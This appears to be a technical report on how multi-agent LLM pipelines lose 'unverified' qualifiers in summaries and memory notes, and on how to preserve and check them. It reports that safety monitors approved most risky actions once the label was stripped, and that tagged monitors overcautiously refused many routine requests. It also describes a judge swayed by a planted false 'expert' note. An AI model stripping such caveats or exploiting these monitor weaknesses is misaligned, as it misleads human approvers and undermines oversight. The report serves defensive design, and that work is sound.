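The full record can stay in a database under the same identifier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already supports this pattern. Its *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the July revision removed sessions, which the protocol had used to link one request to the next. A server now returns an identifier, and the agent includes it in later requests. Agents might never open the full record, so the message must include the caveat along with the identifier.

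Whether a claim is low-stakes depends on how later agents use it. Somebody might look up the certificate for an internal list of possible suppliers, where a mistake would do little harm, and another agent might reuse the result for a contract six months later. Software should therefore require a full, current record before any claim supports a payment, a signature or another action that is hard to undo.

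## How can qualifiers survive summaries and memory?

A qualifier is probably safest when ordinary software copies it from one handoff to the next, so that no language model can rewrite it. The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments in which models rewrote the text and lost the qualifier.

In September 2026, Hu published an audit of ordinary handoffs, with no attacker involved. Each message contained a claim that an action was authorised, and labelled that claim "unverified". Small open models shortened the messages into either summaries for the next agent or notes for an agent's memory. Two stronger models then judged whether each shortened version still conveyed that the claim was unverified.

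The 60 summaries preserved the status fairly well, and much better than the 250 memory notes did. Between 10% and 13% of the summaries lost it outright, depending on the judge, and 17% lost or weakened it.

| Model | Summaries that lost the status (of 12) | Memory notes that lost it (of 50) | Memory notes that lost or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Not tested | 44% | 46% |
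| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 60% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 to 7 | 66% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 90% | 90% |

Llama-3.1-8B never lost the status in its summaries but lost it in 90% of its memory notes. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different messages, but a developer can't assume from tests on summaries that a model's memory notes will preserve the status.

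The samples are small, especially for summaries. A model that lost the status in one summary out of five would still have about a 7% chance of showing no losses in 12 summaries. All the models that did the shortening have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the rates may not apply to the larger models that many companies use. These losses matter because the automated approvers in Hu's experiments were more permissive when the label was missing.

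### Caveats that drift away from their claims

A caveat that has drifted away from its claim is easy to lose at the next handoff. Suppose a model has to condense everything the company knows about the supplier, and writes:

"The supplier holds a safety certificate. The price is fixed for a year. Delivery takes three weeks. Registry check unavailable."

The text still mentions the failed check but doesn't connect it to the certificate. If a second model cuts the text to three sentences, it could easily drop the last one, which no longer seems to affect anything else. Memory software can cause the same loss without rewriting the text. Many systems split text into pieces and retrieve only those that match a search. A search for "safety certificate" would find the first sentence but could easily miss the last, which contains neither word.

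Asking for a careful summary does not always prevent this. When Hu told models to write a faithful summary that kept each claim's source, some Qwen models still made the authorisation the main statement and moved the caveat to the end.

A search for the warning's wording would pass such a summary, so it can miss cases of stripping as well as overcount them.

### A test of three formats

One possible remedy is to move the qualifier out of the prose and into its own field. Hu tested this by writing the same unverified status as prose, as a JSON field and as typed tags, which are bracketed labels that mark what each piece of text is. Two models each summarised 40 messages in every format. The table shows the share of summaries that kept the warning attached to its claim. Ranges mark where the two judges disagreed.

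| Format before the summary | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100% | 20–25% |
| JSON field | 10% | 85–88% |
| Typed tags | 23–35% | 35–42% |

The JSON field worked well with Qwen and very badly with Llama, while the results for prose were the opposite. With 40 messages per cell, each figure could be off by about 10 percentage points, but chance can't explain a gap between 10% and 85%.

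Qwen's result for prose is puzzling, because it didn't lose the status in any of its 12 summaries in the audit. The format test was stricter, because it also counted a weakened warning as a failure, but few summaries in the audit weakened the warning. The exact wording of the message or the prompt probably matters a lot, which is another reason not to rely on any one format.

Neither format would work well in a pipeline that used both models. If the format stayed the same and the losses were independent, about 9% of JSON warnings would survive one summary by each model (0.10 × 0.85), compared with 20% to 25% of warnings in prose.

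Storing a qualifier in a JSON field doesn't protect it if a model rewrites the JSON. The model reads the JSON as text and writes new text, so it can turn the field into a sentence, drop it or change its value. An output schema can force the analysis agent to fill in a verification status, but if "confirmed" is an allowed value, a program that checks only the format would accept it even when the research agent wrote "no_result".

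### Copying records with code

The remedy that follows is to let models read the upstream records without making them responsible for passing the records on. It has six rules:

1. Software saves each claim record under its identifier and never changes it.
2. At every handoff, software copies the saved records into the next message. Nothing that a model writes can overwrite them.
3. A model may add a record. If new evidence changes an old claim, the new record names the one it replaces.
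4. Every factual sentence in a summary cites the identifier of at least one record.
5. Memory stores the records beside the text, and a search that finds the text returns both.
6. Before the final text reaches a person, software looks up the cited records and their parents and joins them to the sentences that cite them.

In the supplier case, suppose the analysis agent finishes on Monday and the drafting agent starts on Wednesday, with only a memory note in between. On Monday, software saves the research agent's record as "cert-1", with its 60% and the failed registry query. The analysis agent reads it and adds "comply-1", the claim that the supplier meets the safety rules. It has no way to alter the 60%, because software forwards "cert-1" directly from the store. Another model then writes a note for memory:

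```json
{
  "note": "Supplier meets our safety rules.",
  "cites": ["comply-1"]
}
```

This model has stripped all the uncertainty from the note. But when the drafting agent searches for the supplier on Wednesday, software returns the note with "comply-1" and its parent, "cert-1". A good drafting agent would mention the doubt, but a careless one might still write "The supplier meets our safety requirements" and cite "comply-1". Although two models would then have overstated the claim, software would follow the identifiers and show the manager the missing information beside that sentence: the certificate is 60% likely to be valid, the copy dates from March and the registry did not answer on 5 October.

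The links also help when the facts change. If the registry confirms the certificate on Tuesday, software saves that reply as "cert-2", which replaces "cert-1". The software can then find and recalculate every record that depends on "cert-1". The likelihood that the supplier complies rises from 0.61 to 0.95, the analysis agent's estimate for a supplier with a valid certificate. In a pipeline that passes along only prose, somebody would have to find and correct every sentence that mentioned the certificate.

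Restoring a lost warning is harder without identifiers. Hu examined 15 notes that had lost the unverified status while passing through a summariser and a memory step. Eleven had also lost the authorisation claim, so their text contained nothing to attach the warning to. An identifier stored beside each note would still link it to the right record.

Software can confirm that "comply-1" exists, but it can't easily tell whether the sentence citing it makes the same claim. A model could cite the price record after a sentence about safety, or include an unsupported claim in a sentence with a valid citation. If the company rejects every sentence without a citation, the model may attach any available identifier. The manager could at least see the mistake if a record about prices appeared beside a claim about safety.

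The records also accumulate. A recommendation that depends on 30 earlier claims could come with 30 records, and a model that has to read them all may overlook the one that matters. Software could forward only the records with a failed check or an open question and leave the rest in the store, though it would need a reliable rule for what to leave out.

Hu recommends attaching the status to the claim as separate data that the approver reads directly, and compares this to message authentication, which lets a receiver detect whether someone has altered a message. But the audit did not build or test a complete design, and the format test shows only what happens when models do the copying. An experiment on the six rules should measure how often models cite the right record and whether they take account of the records they receive. It wouldn't need to measure whether the field survives, since code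 copies it exactly.

### Memory linked to its sources

Two recent memory systems use parts of this design. Their tests measured how well agents answered questions about long conversations, not whether qualifiers survived, so they offer only indirect support.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes MEMIR, which stores three kinds of text separately: exact passages from the conversation, search cues such as names and dates, and claims that a language model has written from the passages. Only claims can count as facts, and each claim must link to at least one passage. When a search finds a passage, MEMIR passes it on with the claim it supports, and it discards any result that has no claim attached. The answering model has instructions to reply "insufficient evidence" when the facts don't settle the question.

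On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100 and the next best system averaged 40.7. The questions most relevant to preserving qualifiers are those a system should decline to answer because the information is missing. MEMIR scored 37.5 on these, and the next best system scored 25. If the test's ten categories are equal in size, MEMIR handled 15 of 40 such questions correctly and the next best system handled 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

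MEMIR's main rule would not stop uncertainty stripping. It requires each claim to have a supporting passage, but the claim can be more certain than the passage. "The certificate is valid" could link to "about 60% likely to be still valid" and count as a fact. The answering model receives the passage along with the claim, so the doubt is still available if the model uses the passage.

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model writing memory notes has to select what to keep before anyone knows the next question. In the paper's example, a summary reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", which is adequate until someone asks whether a snack is safe. Similarly, an "unverified" label may look unnecessary when the summary is written but matter later, when someone wants to sign a contract based on the claim.

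The TierMem system keeps the full conversation in an unchangeable log, divided into numbered pages, and links each summary to the pages behind it. A small model called a router decides whether the summaries are enough to answer a question. If not, the system reads the linked pages first and searches the rest of the log only if it still needs more information.

| Method on the LoCoMo test | Accuracy | Input tokens per question |
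|---|---|---|
| Always read the full log | 87.3% | 7,398 |
| TierMem | 85.1% | 3,396, plus 584 for the router |
| Summaries only | 75.5% | Not compared here |

Zhu and colleagues report a 54% reduction in input tokens, but that figure excludes the router's own input. With it included, the reduction is about 46%.

They also tested the links separately. Without them, the system went back to the log about as often but had to search all of it. Adding the links raised accuracy on those questions from 77.5% to 81.7%. This is modest evidence for keeping identifiers beside summaries, even when a search might find the source anyway.

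The router is the weak point for qualifiers. It sent the system to the log in only about 72% of the cases where the summaries were inadequate. It was trained to look for missing details such as exact values, negations and the source of a statement, but a claim that has lost its qualifier can look complete. If somebody asks whether the supplier is compliant, "The supplier is compliant" seems to answer the question, so the router may not send the system to the log. A company could avoid depending on the router for important decisions by making the system open the original pages before every payment or signature.

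### Confidence scores and attention weights in a debate

The other carriers are meant to make the next model use the uncertainty it receives. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) tested two of them in debates, where three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and then answered again. After each round, software used each copy's token probabilities to estimate how uncertain it was.

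In one version, the next prompt included each agent's confidence as a number from 1 to 10. The other version changed the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. It divided the weights on each agent's answer by that agent's uncertainty, then rescaled them to keep the total the same. For example, if three answers each get 20% of the attention and the first agent is half as uncertain as the others, its answer ends up with 30% and the others with 15% each.

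| Carrier | Mistral-7B, real estimate | Mistral-7B, perfect estimate | Llama-3-8B, real estimate | Llama-3-8B, perfect estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 53% | 63% | 63% |
| Number in the prompt | 54% | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Attention weights | 55% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

The table shows average accuracy, with token entropy as the real estimate. The "perfect estimate" came from software that already knew the right answers, so those results show only what a carrier could achieve with ideal information. With the real estimate, neither carrier improved accuracy by more than two points, which is within the margin of error. Attention weights made much better use of the perfect estimate than numbers in a prompt did, but they couldn't make up for the poor quality of the real one, which had an average AUROC of 0.63.

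Neither method would suit the supplier's pipeline. Yoffe and colleagues scaled the confidence numbers so that the agents' average was 5. If all three agents are very unsure, each gets a 5, just as if all three were nearly certain. With only one sender, the number is always 5, so the research agent's 60% would disappear. The attention method has the same limitation, because rescaling cancels any doubt that all the answers share. Rescaling is reasonable in a debate, which aims to pick the best of several answers, but the manager needs to know whether the only answer is good enough.

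### Hidden states

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, a model's hidden state (the numbers it computes internally) conveyed doubt better than a score or a verbal description. They suggest three ways to include this information in a handoff. A small program could turn the hidden state into a risk score, which is simple but discards most of the detail. The sender could instead convert the hidden state into a few extra inputs that the next model processes like words, or pass along some of its internal state directly.

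The last two options require a way to make the two models compatible and access to the internals of both, which rules out most closed models. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that hidden states are harder for people to interpret than text, and recommend adding a readable summary when a person has to inspect the handoff.

The same group then built a system that revises the doubt as evidence arrives. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, have the first agent pass on a list of possible answers. Each one comes with a weight for how likely it is and a piece of the hidden state related to it. When new evidence appears, the system updates each weight w:

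new wᵢ ∝ [(1 − α) × old wᵢ + α × pᵢ] × exp(ρᵢ)

Here p is the probability based on the new evidence alone, α sets how much to rely on that evidence, and ρ is a learned adjustment for each answer. The symbol ∝ means the system then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

For the certificate, suppose the list is "valid" at 0.60, "expired" at 0.30 and "revoked" at 0.10. The analysis agent then finds a recent letter from an insurer that mentions the certificate. If α is 0 and the system has learned an adjustment of 1 for "valid" and 0 for the others, "valid" rises to 0.80, "expired" falls to 0.15 and "revoked" falls to 0.05. The system couldn't make this update from a bare confidence score of 0.60, because the score doesn't identify the alternatives.

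LProp gave better answers than four other methods and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, on all four question sets and with both models tested. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, its answers scored 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the next best method, and its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.70. It also used the fewest tokens in every test.

The comparison favours LProp somewhat because most of the other methods, including SAUP and UProp, estimate how risky an answer is and don't try to correct it. LProp also needs training on questions with known answers. The tests were controlled exchanges in which one agent saw private evidence and another received the handoff and then public evidence, so they don't show how LProp would perform in a working pipeline. The list of possible answers is also fixed at the start, so if it omits one, such as "valid, but for different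 parts", the system can at best put some weight on "other".

| Carrier | What the developer needs | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim record copied by code | A store for records and control over the handoffs | Yes |
| MEMIR | Control over how the agent stores and searches memory | Yes, including the original passages |
| TierMem | A full log and a trained router | Yes, including the original pages |
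| DebUnc, number in the prompt | An uncertainty estimate, here from token probabilities | Yes |
| DebUnc, attention weights | Open models and changes to their code | No |
| Hidden state | Access to the internals of compatible models | No |
| LProp | Hidden states and training on questions with known answers | The answers and weights, but not the hidden states |

A developer could combine these carriers, for example by using a hidden state to help the next agent decide whether to repeat a check, and a claim record to inform the manager. But if a language model writes the readable summary that accompanies the hidden state, it can remove the doubt from that summary too. The manager would then approve the contract based on the summary, while the only remaining sign of doubt would be in a list of numbers that nobody in the company could read.

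## How can an output be checked for overstatement?

A program can check an output for overstatement by comparing each claim with the records behind it. A claim overstates the records if it sounds more certain than they do, applies to more cases, or leaves out a doubt that could change the decision. Even a pipeline that preserves every record needs this check, because a model can cite the right record and still claim more than it supports.

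The check has five steps:

1. Split the output into single claims. A recommendation counts as one, because it implies that the action is justified.
2. Match each claim to its upstream records and, through them, to the evidence.
3. Compare the claim's certainty and scope with those of its record.
4. Confirm that the output still mentions every material assumption and unknown, meaning any that could change the decision.
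5. Pass the claim if it survives these comparisons. If the records supply what is missing, rewrite it and check the new version. Otherwise, flag it for a person.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) also treats overstated exclusivity as overclaiming. "The only certified supplier in the region" would fail the check even if the registry had confirmed this supplier's certificate, because no record covers the other suppliers.

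### The recommendation to sign

The drafting agent wrote: "The supplier meets our safety requirements. I recommend signing the contract." Suppose it cited "comply-1", the record that puts the likelihood of compliance at 0.61.

| Comparison | "The supplier meets our safety requirements" | "I recommend signing the contract" |
|---|---|---|
| Record | "comply-1" and its parent, "cert-1" | None of its own |
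| Certainty | A plain statement, against 0.61 | Unconditional, though nobody has confirmed compliance |
| Scope | No limits, though the record covers the parts in this contract on 5 October | The whole contract, though these records cover only safety |
| Missing doubts | The registry's answer, the parts the certificate covers, a possible newer certificate | The same |
| Result | Rewrite | Flag |

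The records contain enough to rewrite the first sentence: "Nobody has confirmed that the supplier meets our safety rules. Its certificate is about 60% likely to be valid, judging by 50 similar cases, but our copy dates from March and the registry did not answer. We also don't know whether the certificate covers these parts or whether the supplier has a newer certificate." The new version leaves out the 0.61 because two of the numbers used to calculate it are a model's untested estimates.

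The program shouldn't rewrite the recommendation, since choosing between signing and waiting for the registry is the decision itself.

A rewrite should probably put the doubt next to the claim. Hu took 15 notes that had lost their "unverified" status and added it back at the end. Three safety monitors had approved 68% to 85% of the risky actions when the status was missing, and they approved 41% to 69% after it was added back. With the original tag, they had approved at most 8%. The pipeline had also changed the notes' wording, length and assertiveness, so the position of the status may explain only part of the difference.

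Software can help decide which unknowns are material. If the company signs only above 0.90, the registry's answer matters because it would move the estimate from 0.61 to 0.95 or 0.10. But testing one question at a time can miss other material unknowns. Learning whether the certificate covers these parts would move the estimate from 0.61 to 0.64 or 0.04, both too low to sign. If the registry confirms the certificate, however, the coverage question decides whether the company signs, so the program should also test combinations of answers.

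### When confidence may rise

A later agent may raise a claim's likelihood only if it cites new evidence. Software can enforce this by comparing the evidence in the old and new records for the same claim and scope. Another copy of the March certificate isn't new evidence, and neither is agreement from a second agent that saw only the same certificate. If someone finds an arithmetic mistake, a corrected record should replace the faulty one.

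The new evidence must also be strong enough to justify the size of the increase. Going from a likelihood of 0.60 to 0.95 raises the odds from 1.5 to 19, so the evidence must be about 13 times as likely to turn up when the certificate is valid as when it isn't. Suppose an agent cites a recent letter from an insurer that mentions the certificate, and insurers write such letters for 90% of suppliers with valid certificates and 45% of the rest. The letter doubles the odds to 3, which raises the likelihood to only 0.75. A program that checked only for a new citation would have accepted 0.95.

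Capping a conclusion's probability at that of its least likely premise is correct only when the conclusion needs that premise. This simpler check would wrongly reject the 0.61 in the supplier case, which includes the chance that a newer certificate satisfies the rules.

The rule can also be too lenient. A conclusion that needs two independent premises, each with a likelihood of 0.60, can't be more likely than 0.36, yet the rule would allow anything up to 0.60. Software should therefore recalculate the conclusion's likelihood from the formula in the record, and apply the rule only to premises that the record marks as necessary.

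### Comparing the wording

Most sentences contain no number, so the program needs another way to compare certainty. It can count words, which takes little computation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses one list of hedges, such as "might" and "probably", and another of words that add confidence, such as "clearly". It ignores a match if "not" or a similar word appears among the three words before it.

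This list would find "likely" in the research agent's message about the certificate but miss the March date and the unanswered query. A search that ignored capital letters would also count the month of May as a hedge. Strong verbs are also an unreliable sign of overstatement. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which scores scientific claims against their evidence, found that claims that were more overstated used more words such as "guaranteed" and "completely" but slightly fewer verbs such as "demonstrate".

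Belem and colleagues used a language model as a judge to compare two unlabelled texts, A and B, in both orders. Each time, the model explained its reasoning and then chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". If both answers favoured the same text but differed in strength, the researchers kept the milder one. If the answers favoured different texts, they recorded a tie.

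Showing both texts together helps because scoring them separately can miss a difference in certainty. An older classifier gave a sentence a certainty score of 0.997 with "suggested" and 0.999 with "strongly support".

Belem and colleagues checked the judge on 240 pairs of texts against the answers of 129 people. The judge's correlation with the consensus was 0.47 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking), while the average person's correlation with everyone else's consensus was 0.34. The judge therefore matched the consensus better than the average participant did, but people agreed so little (about 0.25) that the consensus is itself a rough standard. Ordinary readers may agree even less, because participants first had to pick the majority's answer in at least four of five practice examples.

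Testing the judge on known changes shows its errors more clearly. The researchers had models edit scientific sentences to make them more certain, less certain or equally certain. They then tested an early version of the judge, which had three possible answers instead of five. The table shows its verdicts on 100 pairs of each kind.

| Actual change | Judged more certain | Judged less certain | Tie | Verdict depended on order |
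|---|---|---|---|---|
| More certain | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Less certain | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |

When the verdict on a pair depends on the order of its sentences, recording a tie is sensible for estimating an average rate. A company guarding against overstatement could flag those pairs instead, which would catch 97 of the strengthened sentences rather than 91 but raise false alarms on unchanged ones from 9 to 34.

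The five-point scale has been validated only for texts that make the same claim. It isn't suitable for comparing "the certificate is about 60% likely to be valid" with "the supplier meets our safety requirements", so the program has to pair statements that make the same claim before it compares their wording.

### Checking claims against evidence

Comparing the wording also fails if the upstream text was already too confident. An entailment detector instead checks whether one text, if true, guarantees that another is true. "The certificate is about 60% likely to be valid" does not entail "the certificate is valid", so a good detector would reject that change.

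But the detector would accept an output that omits something important. "The company has a copy from March" follows from the research agent's record, even though it leaves out the failed query. The detector would also accept an unnecessary hedge, because "the certificate may be valid" follows from a registry confirmation. Checking whether each important item in the record also follows from the output could catch both problems.

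*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) prompts a judge to label each claim in a scientific paper as supported, overstated, contradicted, interpretation or not covered, using a sheet of evidence from that paper. The judge must quote the evidence for its choice, and a repeated opinion doesn't count as support.

The last rule is especially useful in a pipeline. The analysis agent's statement that the supplier complies isn't evidence for the drafting agent's identical statement, but the March copy and the registry log can be used to judge how well supported it is. A developer would still have to test how reliably a model applies these labels to business records.

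Splitting the check into smaller questions may help. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had models score texts from 1 to 10 on separate questions about things like accuracy and attribution. A small network trained on English examples then used the scores to judge whether each text was faithful to its source.

With one large model, the checklist method averaged 81.6% accuracy on answers in four other languages, compared with 76.7% when the model gave a direct verdict. This measure gives faithful and unfaithful answers equal weight. Two existing checklist methods scored 77.5% and 78.1%, so much of the improvement may have come from the training. The test covered unfaithful answers in general, not lost qualifiers specifically.

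### How judging models fail

A poor judge model can make a pipeline appear to lose far more qualifiers than it does. In Hu's audit of 60 summaries, GPT-4o-mini labeled 75% as having lost their "unverified" status, while the two stronger judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, labeled 10% to 13% that way. In every case where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the other two, it had flagged a loss and they had not.

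GPT-4o-mini had no "weakened" label, so the comparison is not exact. But if the stronger judges were right, at most about 10 of its 45 reports of a loss were correct, even counting weakened warnings as losses.

Qwen2.5-7B, another small judge, had the opposite problem. It never labelled a memory note "lost", and it called all 163 notes that Qwen2.5-14B had labelled "lost" only weakened. Hu chose the stronger pair of judges because they usually agreed, including on 56 of the 60 summaries. However, no people labelled the texts, so the two judges could have shared some mistakes.

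Anyone using a model to compare two reports for overstatement should ask it which one sounds more certain, not which is better. According to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Lee and colleagues (2025) found that judging models penalise expressions of uncertainty, so a model asked to pick the better report might choose the one that dropped the doubt.

Some information is best kept from the judge:

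- **Who wrote each text.** In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels alone changed judges' verdicts. They favoured experts over other people, people over language models, and responses labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950. The program should remove labels on the texts but keep the dates of the evidence, because the age of the March copy matters.
- **Formatting.** Four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content. They chose it 73% to 97% of the time, against an average of 57% for two people. That test concerned quality, not certainty, but turning both the claim record and the output into plain sentences is an easy precaution.
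- **Earlier verdicts.** *Grounded but Not Immune* describes a judge that used tools to confirm that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows, but failed the run anyway because a false note from an "expert" said something was wrong. A drafting agent's remark that "compliance has already reviewed this" might push a judge toward approval in the same way.

Stronger judges are still sensitive to answer order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping two answers changed 32% of verdicts from a small Qwen model and 14.7% from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7.

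The same paper found that majority votes don't reliably help, because judges make some of the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues found among judges, the paper's formula gives 85%. With a correlation of 0.5 it gives 82%, hardly better than one judge.

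### How many flags are right?

Suppose a check examines 1,000 claims, of which 10% are overstated. It catches 80% of the overstated claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others. That gives 80 correct flags and 90 false ones, so only 47% of the 170 flags are right. That percentage depends heavily on how common overstatement is.

| Share of claims overstated | Claims flagged | Flags that are right | Overstated claims missed |
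|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 7% | 2 |
| 10% | 170 | 47% | 20 |
| 40% | 380 | 84% | 80 |

If the same check is run on two pipelines, a larger share of its flags will therefore be false in the one that overstates less often. If most flags are wrong, reviewers may start to ignore them.

Checking the 170 flagged claims a second time, with the same error rates and independent errors, would leave 73 flags, 88% of them correct. But missed overstatements would rise from 20 to 36. If the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, the second will remove fewer false flags.

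The flag rate is also a poor estimate of how often the pipeline overstates. Here it is 17%, although only 10% of claims are overstated. A developer who knows the check's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

### Planting known qualifiers

A developer can measure how often a pipeline loses qualifiers by planting known ones at the start and counting how many reach the final output. The test set might include a 63% likelihood, a document dated 11 March, a failed registry query and an untested assumption. A text search can easily find such unusual details, but someone should check any that seem to be missing, because "nearly two in three" preserves most of the meaning of 63%. Checking the message at every handoff also shows which agent dropped the qualifier.

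The measures that Du and colleagues used for diagnoses would work here. Suppose a developer plants 200 claims:

| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Arrived with the same certainty | 100 |
| Became definite | 44 |
| Became more certain, but not definite | 10 |
| Gained unnecessary hedging | 6 |
| Did not arrive | 40 |

Of the 160 claims that arrived, 63% kept their level of certainty. Those claims are only half of the 200 planted, so the developer should report both figures. Some of the 40 missing claims may have been irrelevant to the final decision, and leaving those out would not be a fault.

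The check itself needs to be tested on pairs of sentences whose difference in certainty is known. Belem and colleagues tested their judge for medical reports on 160 such pairs. They started with 20 uncertain and 20 certain sentences, and paired each with a paraphrase and three versions with progressively larger changes in certainty. They also used these pairs to improve the judge's prompt, so the results couldn't serve as an independent test. A developer should set some pairs aside until the prompt is final.

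The score should record whether the check found the right problem. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave models statistical claims, some with a planted flaw such as an impossibly narrow confidence interval. It separated replies that identified the flaw from those that raised a different concern and those that raised none. Similarly, a check should not get credit for questioning the supplier's prices if it misses the unanswered registry query.

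The tests also need to include claims that should not be hedged. A pipeline that wrote "may be valid" about every certificate would never overstate a doubtful one, but it would make a registry confirmation useless. If the planted record shows that the registry confirmed the certificate that morning, the final text should include that confirmation without a hedge.

Hu's experiments show why such controls matter. The "unverified" tag made three safety monitors more cautious overall. They refused nearly all risky actions, but also 47% to 100% of routine requests, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. Telling monitors to accept only explicitly verified authorisation didn't reliably solve the problem. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B approved far fewer routine requests, even when they carried a "VERIFIED" label.

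Developers should repeat these tests whenever they change a model, a prompt or a message format. Small test sets can miss moderate declines. A developer needs about 200 planted claims for each version of the pipeline to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80% in the share of qualifiers preserved.

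## Why do people approve on false certainty, and what should they be shown?

People can approve a bad contract because they read the request carefully and it sounded certain, or because they were in a hurry and barely read it. Keeping the qualifier addresses the first problem, but it helps with the second only if approvers get few enough requests to read them properly.

### What a lost qualifier costs

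Suppose signing the contract gains the company 10,000 if the supplier is compliant and loses it 40,000 if not. If p is the probability of compliance, the expected gain from signing is

10,000p − 40,000(1 − p) = 50,000p − 40,000

This is positive only when p is above 0.80. In general, with a gain G and a loss L, approval is worthwhile only when p is above L/(G + L).

An analysis agent that takes the certificate as given reports 0.95, and the manager signs. But the probability was really 0.61.

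| Option | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sign now, if compliance were 0.95 likely | Gain of 7,500 |
| Sign now, at the real 0.61 | Loss of 9,500 |
| Refuse | 0 |
| Ask the registry, and sign only if it confirms the certificate | Gain of 4,500, minus the cost of waiting |

The manager reasoned correctly from a wrong number, so more careful reasoning would not have helped. The best option was the last one, asking the registry. There is a 60% chance that it confirms the certificate, in which case the company signs and gains 7,500. Otherwise the company refuses and loses nothing. Asking is therefore worth 4,500 on average, or 3,500 if the registry takes two days and waiting costs 500 a day. But the manager had no reason to ask, because they thought the certificate was valid.

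A lost qualifier changes this decision only if it moves the number across the threshold. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.61 would be inaccurate but harmless here, because the manager should refuse to sign at either figure.

If managers learn to distrust plain statements, stripping can cause needless refusals as well as bad approvals. Suppose half the requests marked "compliant" rest on a confirmed certificate and have a 0.95 probability of being compliant, while the other half are like this one, at 0.61. If the manager can't tell them apart, the average probability is 0.78, and signing loses 1,000 per contract on average. A sensible manager would then refuse them all, including the good half, which would have earned 7,500 each on average.

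### How wording changes reliance

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. One of those three groups saw only plain answers. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

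People who saw only plain answers agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% in the first-person group. They were also less accurate, at 63.9% compared with 72.8%. The general hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, though they might not have been if the AI had been right more often.

People who saw the AI's plain answers showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. When the AI was wrong, they were right only 33% of the time, while people without AI were right 65% of the time on the same questions. People who saw plain answers said they had relied on their own internet search for 19% of the questions, compared with 93% for people without AI.

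The next table compares hedged and plain answers within the two groups that saw both.

| Type of hedge and AI answer | People correct after a plain answer | People correct after a hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| First person, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First person, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| General, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| General, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

This exploratory breakdown suggests that hedges reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. When a wrong answer was hedged, people still responded incorrectly about half the time.

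The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 with plain answers). That gives a company selling such a system a reason to leave hedges out.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people each read 40 AI answers with explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. When the explanations had their default wording, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the text left out doubt that was present in those probabilities.

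In a second experiment, the models were told to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were better calibrated for these responses, but their own answers were no more accurate. They usually didn't know enough to find a better answer, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time across the multiple-choice experiments. A warning should be more useful to the manager, who can phone the registry.

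Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on its exact wording.

| Wording | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences may be noise. Still, people relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure". If an agent turned "about 60% likely" into "most likely", the remaining hedge might do very little to reduce people's reliance on the claim.

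Belem and colleagues cite more recent studies by Wu and colleagues (2025) and Guingrich and colleagues (2026) as evidence that people change their beliefs more when a model's output sounds more confident.

### From quiz questions to approvals

Most of these participants answered quiz or medical questions with little at stake. A manager has more to lose, knows the business and can postpone the decision, so they could give stated doubt more weight. But they may also be busy or under pressure to close the deal. The direction of the effect probably carries over to approvals, but the percentages may not.

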